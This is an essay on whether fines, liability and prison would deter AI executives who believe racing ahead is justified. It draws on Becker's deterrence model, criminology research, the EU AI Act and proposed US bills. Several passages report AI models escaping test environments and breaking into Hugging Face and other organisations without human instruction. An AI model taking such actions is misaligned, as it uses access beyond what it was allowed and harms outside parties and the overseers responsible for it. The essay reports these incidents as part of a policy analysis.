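# Whether Sanctions Deter AI Executives Who Believe Racing Ahead Is Justified

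## Deterrence, personal liability and the penalties AI companies face

Deterrence means preventing an act by threatening a penalty. It differs from physically stopping the act, as when a regulator disconnects a machine, and from removing the person who would commit it, as when a court bars an executive from an industry. Criminal law and much business regulation rely on deterrence. Since 2024, legislators in Europe and the United States have extended it to frontier AI companies, the few firms, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, that build the most capable AI models. Legislators have enacted or proposed sanctions (legal penalties for breaking a rule) that include fines, damages, orders to stop work on a model, and prison for the people in charge.

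Sanctions deter people who weigh the consequences for themselves, and standard deterrence theory starts with this easier case. But some AI leaders say their own lab must stay at the frontier because a worse actor would otherwise lead, and a person who believes that may accept severe personal penalties.

### Becker's model

The National Institute of Justice, the research arm of the US Justice Department, describes deterrence in *Five Things About Deterrence* (2016) as a theory of choice in which people weigh the benefits of a crime against its costs. The idea goes back at least to the eighteenth-century philosophers Cesare Beccaria and Jeremy Bentham. The economist Gary Becker turned it into a formula in his 1968 article *Crime and Punishment*, which the National Bureau of Economic Research later reprinted (Becker 1974).

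Let Y be what a person gets from an offence, p the chance of punishment and f the size of the punishment in money terms. U, for utility, measures how much the person values a given amount. The offence is then worth

EU = p × U(Y − f) + (1 − p) × U(Y)

and the person commits it if this exceeds the utility of the best lawful alternative. Suppose the person values every dollar alike, which economists call risk neutrality. The expression then shrinks to Y − pf. Write g for the extra gain from breaking the rule, and the condition for breaking it becomes g > p × f. The product on the right is the expected penalty.

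A hypothetical company could gain $50 million by skipping a legally required safety test and releasing a model early. If the fine is $200 million and the chance of paying it is 10 percent, the expected penalty is $20 million, so a company that cares only about money would skip the test. If better inspection raised the chance to 30 percent, the expected penalty would be $60 million and the company would run the test. The legislature could also reach $60 million by tripling the fine instead.

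In the simple version of Becker's model, certainty (how likely a sanction is) and severity (how heavy it is) are interchangeable. Inspectors and trials cost money, while raising the fine in a statute costs almost nothing, so economists concluded from Becker's work that the cheapest deterrent is an enormous penalty that courts rarely impose. But a fine cannot take more than the offender has, and certainty and severity are exactly interchangeable only for people who are neutral toward risk. People who dislike risk respond more to a heavier penalty than to a more likely one, and the reverse is true of people who enjoy risk.

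Becker also included non-monetary satisfaction in Y, so his formula covers a leader who counts the fate of the world as a gain. But there may be no realistic value of f large enough to change that leader's choice.

### Certainty and severity

Decades of research on crime have not borne out the idea that harsher punishment can make up for a lower chance of being caught. *Deterrence*, a review for economists by the criminologist Daniel Nagin (2013), found that lengthening already long prison sentences has at most a modest deterrent effect, and that studies of capital punishment give no useful information about deterrence. The main lesson for policymakers from a second review he published that year, as summarised by the National Institute of Justice, is that even draconian punishment does little to deter offenders who see only a slim chance of being caught.

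Nagin later refined this argument in a chapter, also titled *Deterrence*, for a volume on criminal justice reform. He argued that the certainty of apprehension deters crime, which is a narrower claim than that the certainty of punishment does. Punishment requires someone to detect the offence, a prosecutor to bring a case, a court to convict and a judge to pass sentence. If those steps have chances of 30, 80, 50 and 100 percent, the overall chance of punishment is 12 percent. Nagin's evidence is about the risk of getting caught, which for an AI company depends on whether anyone outside it can tell that it trained a forbidden model or skipped a required test.

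These findings may not carry over to AI executives, for two reasons. First, most of the research concerns ordinary crime, and many ordinary offenders act on impulse or have little idea what sentence they face. A chief executive has lawyers who read the statute, so both the severity of the penalty and the low odds of prosecution may have more influence. Second, Nagin's result on severity is about adding years to sentences that were already long, and he listed the effect of shorter prison sentences among the priorities for future research. The current proposal for AI executives is to go from no prison to some prison, and the evidence he reviewed on that step is thinner.

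### Why a fine on a company may miss the person who decides

Becker's formula describes one person who both takes the gain and bears the penalty. In a company, however, shareholders pay the fine, while the executive who made the decision may benefit from a bonus, a higher share price or a new round of funding, and may have left before any regulator acts.

When the expected penalty is $60 million, early release is a bad deal for the company above. But if its chief executive owns 2 percent of the shares and would personally gain $5 million from the release, her share of the expected penalty is only $1.2 million. She therefore releases the model, and the other shareholders bear most of the loss.

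Personal liability, which penalizes individual executives and not only the company, is meant to close this gap. If the executive also faces a 3 percent chance of a prison term that she would pay $200 million to avoid, her expected penalty rises by $6 million, to $7.2 million, which exceeds her expected gain from the release. A company can often insure its executives or reimburse them for money they lose, but it cannot serve a prison sentence for them.

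However, personal liability makes punishment less certain. A regulator who fines a company usually has to show what the company did, but a prosecutor who wants to imprison an executive must normally prove what that person knew, which is harder in an organisation where dozens of people share each decision. Nagin's findings suggest that the lower chance of punishment can weaken deterrence more than the heavier penalty strengthens it.

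### Penalties that legislators have enacted

The enacted laws aimed specifically at frontier developers rely on fines against companies. The largest are European. Article 101 of the EU's AI Act allows the European Commission to fine the provider of a general-purpose AI model up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. The fixed sum matters only for providers with a turnover below 500 million euros. For one with 20 billion euros, the ceiling is 600 million. (The Act's better-known maximum of 7 percent or 35 million euros is in Article 99 and covers prohibited practices such as social scoring.)

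Under the EU AI Act, the European Commission can fine a provider of general-purpose models only if it finds that the provider acted intentionally or negligently. Grounds for a fine include breaking the Act's rules on these models, giving the Commission misleading information and refusing it access to a model for evaluation. These fining powers apply from 2 August 2026.

Under Article 93, the Commission can also require a provider to restrict a model's availability on the European market, withdraw it or recall it. A provider that ignores such a measure can be fined under Article 101. For a company that sells access to its models, losing the European market could cost more than the fine.

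American state laws set much lower penalties. California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on 1 January 2026. Its heaviest duties fall on developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a safety framework, follow it, and report critical safety incidents to the state. The maximum civil penalty is $1 million per violation, and only the state's attorney general can seek it. For a company at the revenue threshold, that is 0.2 percent of annual revenue. A company would need a large number of violations for its total penalties to approach the European ceiling.

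Other states have taken up frontier AI measures, including Illinois with SB 315 and New York with the RAISE Act. The RAISE Act's maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, so as of December 2026 no company can yet be penalized under it.

None of the European, Californian or New York provisions carries a prison term for executives, but an older federal law might. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) makes hacking a crime punishable by imprisonment. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of a test environment and breached Hugging Face, an AI software company, without direct human instruction. Anthropic then disclosed that its models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations during security evaluations. In *AI Gone Rogue*, Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026),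 lawyers at Ballard Spahr, asked whether a company could be liable under the CFAA when the intruder is an autonomous agent. The Act's main access offences require intentional access, but no person at the companies intended these break-ins.

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the heads of six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it, so in Becker's terms its expected legal penalty is zero, though a breach might damage a company's reputation. Under California's law, by contrast, a large developer can owe a penalty for departing from its own published safety framework.

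### Proposals for prison and dissolution

The bills before Congress go much further, and they differ in what a prosecutor would have to prove about a defendant's state of mind. In criminal law, people act knowingly when they are aware of what they are doing, recklessly when they are aware of a serious risk and take it anyway, and negligently when they are unaware of a risk they should have noticed.

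The harshest proposal is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, from Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat. Their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, describes a prison term of up to 20 years for individuals and a "corporate death penalty" (forced dissolution) for companies. The summary applies these penalties to attempts to circumvent the ban as well as violations, and does not specify a required mental state. In *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, Sanders's office compared the prison term to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons.

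That was on 3 September. Later that month the two sponsors introduced the bill, S. 5493 in the Senate and H.R. 10538 in the House, with more specific penalties. According to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*, a person who recklessly breaks some of its rules would risk a fine and up to 20 years in prison, while others could be barred from the AI industry for a decade. Tom's Guide reported in *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* that the prison terms would apply to certain company decision-makers and to individuals outside any company. Companies could lose their authorisation to operate and forfeit intellectual property and other assets.

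The bill's two main prohibitions would not be equally easy to enforce. One is a pause on advanced AI. Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, reported that it would cover systems trained with 10^25 or more operations. The pause would begin at once and last until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had its staff and rules in place. After that, a company would need a charter from the department to build or sell such systems. An inspector can check a count of operations against a data centre's records.

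The permanent ban on superintelligence is harder to police. It covers any system that exceeds human cognitive performance in most domains, or that could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. Prosecutors and defendants could argue for years over whether a model meets that description, which makes punishment less certain. The sponsors partly address this with a list of warning signs. According to Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), these "precursor characteristics" include the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, and to modify the system's own functions.

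Under the recklessness standard, a prosecutor would have to show only that an executive knew of the risk of building a forbidden system and went ahead, not that the executive wanted to build one. Several AI leaders have publicly warned of catastrophic risk, and those warnings would be useful evidence of what they knew. But the Model Penal Code, the template for much American criminal law, defines recklessness as disregard of a risk that is substantial and unjustifiable. A defendant who sincerely believed that a worse actor would otherwise win the race could try to argue that the risk was justified. A court might well answer that Congress had settled the question by banning the activity.

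The AI Agent Accountability Act, proposed by Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, would extend the CFAA to hacking by AI agents (Graham, *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*, 1 October 2026). According to MeriTalk, an operator would be liable for knowingly running an agent that recklessly causes hacking damage or loss. A developer would face criminal and civil liability for failing to install reasonable safeguards against hacking when it "knew, or had reason to know" what its agent could do.

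"Reason to know" is a low bar, close to negligence, and it would resolve much of the uncertainty that the Ballard Spahr lawyers identified. The operator's standard is less clear. Recklessness normally describes a person's state of mind, but on MeriTalk's description it applies to the agent, so courts would have to decide whose awareness counts. Murphy said that the bill forces the heads of big AI companies to "develop responsibly or face prison time". The bill would also let the federal and state attorneys general sue to block operators and developers, which could restrain them even if they don't fear punishment.

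Three other bills rely on company-level sanctions or on stop orders:

- The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, Hawley's S. 2938, would set up federal testing of the most powerful models and fine companies that do not comply at least $1 million a day, according to LegisLetter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*. At that rate a company would owe $365 million after a year.
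- The AI LEAD Act would let people harmed by AI systems bring product-liability claims, as the Office of Sen. Josh Hawley explained in *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims*.
- The AI Kill Switch Act would authorise the Department of Homeland Security to order companies to shut down or slow models that the government considers too dangerous, according to Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026).

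### Where the bills stand in December 2026

The Sanders-Casar bill has not left committee. Any bill that Congress has not passed lapses when the current session ends on 3 January 2027, so the sponsors of all five would have to reintroduce them. Sanders plans to do so in January, TechRadar reported in *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'*.

He will face a friendlier Congress. 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice and campaigns on AI risk, put the Democrats' result in the November midterms at a minimum of 250 House seats and 56 Senate seats. With 56 senators, a united Democratic caucus would need four Republicans to reach the 60 votes that overcome a filibuster. There is some Republican support, since Hawley sponsors several of these bills.

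The Trump administration opposes binding regulation, and its Executive Order 14409 rules out mandatory licensing of new models before release. Overriding a veto takes 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate, which leaves the Democrats 40 representatives and 11 senators short. 80,000 Hours therefore expects a strong standalone AI bill to be very hard to pass, but sees better prospects for whistleblower protection, mandatory incident reports and possibly kill switches. None of those measures would put an executive in prison for racing, though the first two would make people outside the company more likely to find out about it.

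## The case that fines and prison will deter AI executives

Supporters of these proposals expect AI executives to respond to legal threats much as other manufacturers do. At a Senate hearing on 30 September 2026, Hawley called AI agents a product and said that whoever builds one recklessly should answer for the damage. He said that if AI companies knew they would be liable, maybe they would "pay a little bit more attention" to how they train their models, according to MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules*. He sounded more confident a day later, when he and Murphy announced the AI Agent Accountability Act and he said that liability would give the companies "every incentive" to keep their products safe, according to MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*.

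Representative Ro Khanna, a Democrat from Silicon Valley, made a similar argument after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay on 12 September calling for slower AI development. Khanna thought Amodei had not gone nearly far enough. In a video quoted in the Los Angeles Times article *California lawmakers urge criminal penalties, emergency legislation to rein in unchecked AI*, he said that anyone whose AI breaks the law "should either face liability or criminal sanction". He also wants to ban AI that improves itself.

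In *no one is personally accountable for AI. This must change*, the investor Giorgos Tsetis (2026) proposed making AI leaders personally responsible for the safety of their products, and left open whether their liability should be civil or criminal. He draws on his experience at Nutrafol, a hair-growth supplement company that he co-founded and led for almost a decade under similar rules. He also has stakes in AI companies, including Anthropic, xAI, the computing company Positron AI and Lila, which uses AI for scientific research. Personal liability might raise those companies' costs, but he believes it would also win them public trust, as he says it did for Nutrafol.

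### Fines that a company can absorb

Tsetis describes company penalties as "just another line item" because they are often a small fraction of a firm's turnover and valuation. An AI leader can make billions from a decision with no personal risk if it goes wrong. He points out that an executive who misstates revenue to investors can already be held personally responsible, and liability for dangerous decisions would apply the same rule to safety.

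Two developments since the summer support the view that financial penalties are weak. One large AI provider has rewritten its commercial terms so that business customers are "solely responsible" for its AI's mistakes, according to the law firm Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn’t Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026). Such a contract can shift the cost of a civil claim to a customer, but it cannot shift a criminal conviction. Damages also depend on a victim who is willing to sue, and victims can have commercial reasons not to, which prosecutors do not share. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the smaller company formed a partnership with OpenAI to repair the damage and did not go to court. Slabe (2026), in *Make AI Companies Criminally Liable for Preventable Harm*, called this a rational choice for a firm that depends on the wider industry, though he allowed that it may have recovered its losses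 privately.

But Slabe also gives a reason to doubt that companies can always treat penalties as an ordinary business expense. Convicting a company endangers its shareholders' capital and its officers' careers. A court can order the company to withdraw a model, or put it on probation and supervise its compliance programme. An executive who cares mainly about keeping the lab at the frontier may fear losing a model more than any fine.

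Prison is also the hardest of these penalties to impose. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told the September hearing that criminal law has a place, but that the need to prove intent could limit hacking laws written for human offenders. According to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026), he urged Congress to adopt strict liability, which makes a developer responsible for harm even if it was careful. That would make a penalty much more certain, but in civil cases the company would usually pay it rather than the executive.

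Officials have begun to pursue individuals under existing law. By November Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, had sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. He has also opened a criminal investigation into both, according to The Capitol Forum's *It's Time to Hold AI Companies Liable*. These steps make Tsetis's claim that AI leaders risk nothing personally look overstated, though neither is a judgment against Altman.

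### Money, mission and mixed motives

In an essay for Common Dreams, the economist Dean Baker wrote that AI leaders are endangering other people for personal profit, so the prospect of losing their fortunes and spending much of their lives in prison would make them more careful. Baker, who co-founded the Center for Economic and Policy Research, a Washington think tank, compares them to drunk drivers, whom the law jails for making an accident more likely. He does not trust the Trump administration to regulate AI or prosecute its makers in the public interest, so he looks to state prosecutors and civil suits.

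Les Leopold wants to replace the profit motive with a "stay-out-of-jail motive". In his Common Dreams article *If AI Commits a Crime, We Already Know Who to Charge*, he predicted that one serious prosecution could change the industry almost overnight.

If Baker is right about executives' motives, his conclusion follows fairly easily, because ten years in prison would change a billionaire's life far more than another billion dollars would. But executives who justify racing ahead would dispute his account of their motives. He supports it mainly by pointing to how much money is at stake, which cannot establish why they are building the technology. An executive who wanted to get rich and one who wanted to keep a dangerous technology out of worse hands might both build a frontier lab, and both would become wealthy if it succeeded.

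The drunk-driving comparison has the same weakness, because a drunk driver usually has no better reason for driving than convenience. An executive who believes racing ahead is justified sees himself more like a man who has been drinking but drives an injured passenger to hospital because he thinks nobody else will. He may be wrong about the alternatives, and the law may rightly punish him, but the threat of jail will deter him only if it outweighs his belief that someone will die if he doesn't drive.

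Advocates can still make their case without Baker's premise, because few people are wholly committed to anything. Someone who sincerely believes in a lab's mission may also want to keep their house, their reputation and time with their children. A threat can deter that person without changing the belief, as long as it makes breaking the rule worse overall than obeying it.

The chief executive in the earlier example can gain $5 million by skipping a safety test but faces an expected personal penalty of $7.2 million, so she runs the test if she cares only about money. Suppose she also believes the world is better off with her lab ahead, and would pay $1 million of her own money for the head start. Skipping the test is now worth $6 million to her, which is still less than the expected penalty, so she runs it. She skips it only if she values the head start at more than $2.2 million. If the chance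 of prison rises from 3 percent to 10 percent, that threshold rises to $16.2 million.

The example partly supports the advocates, because many legal duties delay a lab by only a few days or weeks, and even a strong believer may not value a few weeks very highly. But when the odds of prison are low, even a modest belief in the mission is enough to outweigh the threat, especially for someone rich enough to think of $2.2 million as a small sum. The calculation also assumes that she places a finite value on the mission, which she may not do if she thinks that losing the race could mean the end of humanity.

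Whether penalties deter a committed leader depends largely on what she would have to give up to obey the law. Under the Hawley-Murphy bill, a developer could avoid liability by installing reasonable safeguards against hacking, and go on building more capable models. A committed leader could comply and keep most of her lead. Under Khanna's proposed ban on self-improving AI, a leader who thinks self-improvement will decide the race would expect to lose to any rival that ignored the ban. Hawley's modest prediction of "a little bit more attention" is therefore easier to defend than the claim that prison would stop a committed leader from racing.

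None of these advocates offers evidence on how many AI leaders have mixed motives, or how strong their self-interest is compared with their beliefs. Hawley avoids the issue. He said at the hearing that he did not know whether AI threatens humanity, and he objected to companies that warn of catastrophe and then disclaim responsibility for the harm.

### What a leader asks for and hears

Tsetis also argues that personal exposure changes what a leader knows. A safety checklist sets out which tests to run, he writes, but exposure makes a leader worry about what the list leaves out. The leader then pushes teams to look for risks and makes sure to hear about problems before managers play them down. Tsetis says exposure also makes a leader willing to slow down or say no when money or a competitive edge is at stake.

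AI companies have missed problems they could have found by looking. Slabe notes that nobody at Anthropic had noticed its models' three intrusions until the Hugging Face breach prompted the company to review its evaluation runs. Because of what the company called a misunderstanding, the test environments were not sealed off. A chief executive who feared prosecution might have ordered that review sooner.

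However, even an executive who fears punishment can learn only about problems the company is able to detect. Chris Painter, president of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, told the same Senate hearing that agents work too fast and in too great a volume for people to supervise them in detail, so companies rely on AI systems to monitor other AI systems (Krishnan, 2026, *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident*). Fear of prison might persuade an executive to spend more on monitoring, but it would not guarantee that the monitors work.

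The benefit also depends on what a prosecutor has to prove. American food and drug law, which covers supplements, allows the government to convict a responsible executive of a misdemeanour without proving that the executive knew of the violation. Someone in Tsetis's old job therefore had good reason to look for problems, because ignorance was no defence. For AI, he proposes consequences for leaders who release a system they know poses serious risks, who underfund safety teams or ignore their warnings, or who hide problems from regulators and the public.

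Most of those tests depend on what the leader knew. Under such a rule, every warning that reaches the chief executive could be used as evidence against her, so she may prefer not to receive it. The "reason to know" standard that the Hawley-Murphy bill applies to developers reduces this problem, because a prosecutor could rely on questions she should have asked.

Better information helps only if it also changes the decision. The Capitol Forum cites a Wall Street Journal report about the person who allegedly killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, after receiving messages about gun violence from ChatGPT. OpenAI's systems had flagged the account, and alarmed staff recommended that the company intervene. The warning reached people with the power to act on it, but they decided not to.

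A leader who believes racing ahead is justified might accept every word of a warning about a dangerous model and still conclude that a rival's version would be worse. Tsetis never faced that argument at Nutrafol, because nobody believes a competitor selling more hair supplements would lead to disaster.

### Deterring the people a chief executive depends on

Sanctions could also work even if no threat would deter the chief executive, because training a frontier model depends on many other people. Directors approve the spending, lawyers review the plans, engineers run the training, insurers cover some of the losses, and suppliers provide chips and data centres. If enough of them refuse to take part, the chief executive cannot go ahead.

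Engineers should also be easier to deter than executives, because they gain less from the offence. Suppose an engineer would earn a $50,000 bonus for working on a forbidden training run, and would pay $20 million to avoid prison. A 1 percent chance of prison costs her the equivalent of $200,000, so she refuses. Any chance above 0.25 percent is enough to deter her.

The threat of fines or prison can stop a training run even if it deters only one of the people whose consent is needed. If five people must consent and the threat gives each a 30 percent chance of refusing, the chance that at least one refuses is 1 − 0.7^5, or about 83 percent. This assumes that they decide independently. People who join the same lab often share its view of the race, and if all five think alike, the figure falls towards 30 percent.

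To deter AI executives, the law would have to reach them, and current proposals do so unevenly. Tom's Guide reports that, within companies, the Sanders-Casar bill's prison terms would apply to certain decision-makers, which may leave out most engineers. The Tom's Hardware headline *Bernie Sanders proposes 20 year prison sentence for AI devs*, however, suggests that ordinary developers would face prison.

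Lawyers are more exposed than engineers in one way, because their professional rules already forbid them to help a client do something they know is a crime, and a lawyer who does so can lose the right to practise. That would matter most for a clear prohibition, such as a limit on the computing operations used in training. If the law instead banned "superintelligence", a lawyer could more easily persuade herself that a model falls short of it.

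If courts held developers strictly liable, their insurers would expect to pay more claims and would raise prices or refuse cover, even without a threat of prison. The company-level penalties that Tsetis dismisses could therefore still deter a lab, unless it were rich enough to go without insurance.

The people around the leader must also be able to refuse without being overruled. OpenAI's directors removed Altman as chief executive in November 2023. As the law scholars Fan and Nguyen recount, the company rehired him and reconfigured its board, and he later regained a seat on it. Microsoft, its main investor and supplier of computing power, and most of its employees had taken his side. The directors were not responding to a legal threat, so the episode is little evidence about deterrence, but it does show that the board's formal authority was not enough and that the staff's threat to leave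 helped reverse its decision within days. The same staff could in principle stop a training run if fear of prosecution turned them against it.

Individual refusals are much less effective. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned in September 2026 and accused the companies of "gambling with our lives". His post circulated widely, and Amodei called for a slower pace soon afterwards, though the timing alone does not show that the post prompted him. A lab can usually replace a researcher who leaves, and each departure makes the remaining staff a little more likely to agree with the chief executive. Refusal is more effective when many employees act together, or when the person refusing controls something the lab cannot quickly replace, such as its supply of chips.

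## The case that committed leaders will accept punishment as a cost

The chief executive in the earlier examples obeys the law unless she thinks her lab's head start is worth more than a few million dollars. Critics of the proposed penalties doubt that the people who run frontier labs are like her. The race justification is that a worse actor would lead if the executive's own lab did not. An executive who sincerely believes this may be a committed leader, someone who would accept personal loss for the lab's mission. He can know the law, judge his chance of conviction correctly and fear prison as much as anyone, and still decide to break the law.

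### Adding the mission to Becker's formula

In the simple model, a person breaks a rule when the private gain g exceeds the expected penalty p × f. Becker left room for non-monetary gains, so the mission can have a term of its own. Write m for the value the leader puts on what the breach does for the mission. He breaks the rule if

g + m > p × f

The size of m depends on how much the breach raises the chance that the leader's lab will lead, and on how much he would give up for each percentage point of that chance. A leader who cares enormously about winning can still have a small m if the breach barely helps.

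A billionaire may hardly notice a fine, so it makes more sense to measure a committed leader's choices in years of freedom. Suppose he thinks a breach would raise his lab's chance of leading by 1 percentage point, and he would give up 20 years of freedom for 5 points. Ignoring any private gain, the breach is then worth 4 years to him. With a 20-year sentence, the longest in the Sanders-Casar bill, he would lose more than 4 years on average only if his chance of serving it were above 20 percent.

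In Nagin's illustration of the steps from detection to sentencing, the overall chance of punishment was 12 percent. At those odds, this leader would break the rule unless the sentence exceeded 33 years. The table below varies only the number of points for which he would give up 20 years.

| Points for which he would give 20 years | Value of the breach to him | Chance of prison above which 20 years deters him | Sentence that deters him at a 12 percent chance |
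|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 year | 5% | over 8 years |
| 5 | 4 years | 20% | over 33 years |
| 2 | 10 years | 50% | over 83 years |
| 1 | 20 years | none | over 167 years |
| 0.5 | 40 years | none | over 333 years |

Most of the prison sentences in the last column are longer than anyone could serve. If the leader is 50 and expects to live to 85, his expected penalty is at most 35 years in prison, even if punishment is certain. If the breach is worth more to him than those 35 years, a life sentence will not deter him.

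A leader who thinks the race will decide whether humanity survives could easily accept punishment. If he believes humanity will survive only if his lab leads, raising the lab's chance of leading by one percentage point would save 80 million lives in expectation. If he would die to save a few thousand strangers, the threat of prison could not rationally deter him.

The table also overstates how well long sentences deter, because it counts every year in prison equally. Becker treated the harm of imprisonment as a discounted sum, in which distant years weigh less than the next few. If the leader discounts the future at 5 percent a year, a 40-year sentence is only about 1.4 times as bad as a 20-year one. Doubling the maximum sentence would lower the chance of punishment needed to deter him from 20 percent to about 15 percent, rather than to 10 percent.

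In this example, whether prison deters the leader depends on what the rule forbids. Suppose a mandatory safety test delays him by two weeks and sets him back a tenth of a point. Skipping it is worth about five months of freedom to him, so a 20-year sentence deters him if the chance of receiving it is above 2 percent. If a ban on training his next model would set him back 10 points, defying it is worth 40 years to him, and he would defy it even if the 20-year sentence were certain. All these figures are invented, and nobody has measured what any AI leader would give up for a point. How much prison a real leader would accept would also depend on his own guess about how much a breach helps, so an executive with an inflated view of his lab is harder to deter than a realistic one.

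### Why the danger itself may not hold him back

Without a legal threat, even a leader who takes extinction seriously might not be careful. The finance scholar David Tan (2025) gives a reason in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, which uses a formal model of a race between two players to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do all the cognitive work humans can. In the model, second place is worth almost nothing, and a catastrophe hurts both players, whoever causes it.

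In a simplified version with made-up numbers, two labs each value leading at 100 and coming second at 0. The first lab to deploy has a 20 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, which each lab values at −1,000. The expected value of deploying first is 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 1,000, or −120. The expected value of letting the rival deploy first is −200, because the catastrophe is just as likely and the lab has no chance of leading. So each lab deploys, even though it expects to be worse off than if nobody had built the technology.

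If the loss from the catastrophe is 10,000, the two figures become −1,920 and −2,000. The gap between them is still 80, because the size of the loss cancels out of the comparison. Tan uses the term "suicide region" for the conditions in which players rationally deploy at an expected loss, and finds that this region grows as the catastrophe gets worse, because more cases turn into losses while the players' choices stay the same.

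These players care only about winning the prize themselves. A leader who believes racing is justified also expects a victorious rival to do harm. If he puts that harm at 100, letting the rival deploy is worth −280 to him, and the gap doubles to 160.

The result depends on the assumption that the rival will deploy if the lab waits. Tan contrasts his model with one by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, in which the players can still choose whether to race. In that model, mutual restraint can be stable if the expected harm from disaster is greater than the advantage of moving first. A leader who is wrong about his rivals' intentions could therefore persuade himself to join a race he might have avoided.

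Tan is more hopeful about penalties than the critics are. A legal penalty falls only on the player who deploys an unsafe system, so it does not cancel out as the shared disaster does. He calculates that private liability removes the suicide region once it reaches the two players' combined loss from the catastrophe, or twice the loss to one. No court could collect damages after an extinction, but he argues that the threat still deters developers because they cannot tell in advance whether a failure would be survivable.

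A penalty of twice the cost of a disaster that might kill billions of people would be far more than any company owns, and prison cannot make up the difference. Tan also proposes making the winner share the prize, which would reduce the reason to be first. That might work better on a leader who wants the prize than on one who thinks the rival is dangerous.

### Guilt and the appeal to higher loyalties

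People also obey the law because they would feel ashamed to break it. Becker allowed for this when he wrote that greater "law-abidingness" would reduce offences. In the formula it is another cost, c, that the offender pays whether or not anyone catches him:

g + m > p × f + c

If breaking the law troubles the leader in the example as much as 2 years in prison would, a 20-year sentence deters him when his chance of receiving it is above 10 percent. Without that guilt, the threshold returns to 20 percent.

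*Techniques of Neutralization* (1957), by the sociologists Sykes and Matza, argues against the view that juvenile delinquents live by a moral code opposed to everyone else's. Delinquents often felt guilt or shame, admired honest people and thought some victims off limits, which suggested that they accepted the law's values but found ways to justify breaking it. The paper lists five justifications: denying responsibility, denying the injury, denying that the victim deserved better, condemning the people who condemn you, and appealing to higher loyalties. It argues that people often use these justifications before an offence as well as afterwards, and that the justification makes the offence possible.

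In the appeal to higher loyalties, offenders accept the rule they break but put another obligation above it. Sykes and Matza summarized it as "I didn't do it for myself." The delinquents they described put a small group, such as a gang or a set of friends, ahead of society. An AI leader who cites the race claims to put a larger group first, breaking one country's law for the sake of humanity. That excuse is more respectable and probably more effective, because other people may accept it too. A critic could reply that the leader is still serving a small group, the lab.

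Sykes and Matza admitted that research on their theory was "scattered and fragmentary", and much of the evidence for delinquents' guilt came from the impressions of people who worked with them. But the pattern does not seem to be confined to teenagers. *A Model of Neutralization Techniques* cites research that uses such justifications to explain fraud and embezzlement. An online course on FutureLearn describes collectors and dealers in a probably criminal antiquities trade who made the same kinds of excuses. Most were wealthy and respected, and they cared a great deal about not being seen as criminals.

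People who need an excuse for breaking a rule are easier to deter than people who think they are right to break it. Sykes and Matza set apart those who "fully believe in the 'rightfulness' of their behavior", and gave conscientious objectors, Jehovah's Witnesses and early Christian sects as possible examples. Such people react to punishment with indignation or a sense of martyrdom. An AI leader who was only making excuses to ease his guilt would still find a public conviction humiliating, but one who fully believed in the race might welcome a trial as a chance to make his case. Both could say the same things in interviews, so it is hard for a legislator to know which of them a law has to deter.

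### When a fine becomes a price

Penalties can remove guilt. The best-known evidence comes from *A Fine is a Price* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 2000), a field experiment on parents who were late to collect their children from ten private day-care centres in Haifa, Israel. The experiment ran for 20 weeks in 1998. For the first four weeks, the researchers only counted late arrivals. At the start of the fifth week, six centres chosen at random introduced a fine of 10 shekels (about $2.70) per child, added to the monthly bill, for parents who came more than 10 minutes late. The other four centres changed nothing. The six centres dropped the fine without explanation at the start of the seventeenth week.

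Before the fine, the six centres averaged 8 late arrivals a week each. They averaged about 16 while it was in force and about 19 in the four weeks after it ended. Over the same three periods, the four centres without a fine averaged 10, about 9 and about 8. So the fine roughly doubled late arrivals, and removing it did not reverse the increase.

Gneezy and Rustichini offered two explanations and could not choose between them. The first is that parents learned from the fine how lateness would be punished. The original contract did not mention lateness, so parents may have feared that a centre would do something drastic, such as expelling their child, if they were late too often. Once a centre charged 10 shekels, they concluded that this was the worst that could happen. The second is that the fine changed how parents saw lateness. Before it, they thought a teacher who stayed behind was doing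 them a favour, which they should not abuse. Afterwards, they saw her extra time as a service they could buy as often as they liked.

Both explanations could apply to AI companies. Before a state legislates, an executive who releases a dangerous model has to worry about uncertain consequences, from public anger to emergency legislation. A statute with a maximum of $1 million per violation, like California's, makes one of those consequences precise and cheap. A leader who already believes in his mission may find it easier to break a rule if his company can pay for the breach and consider the matter closed.

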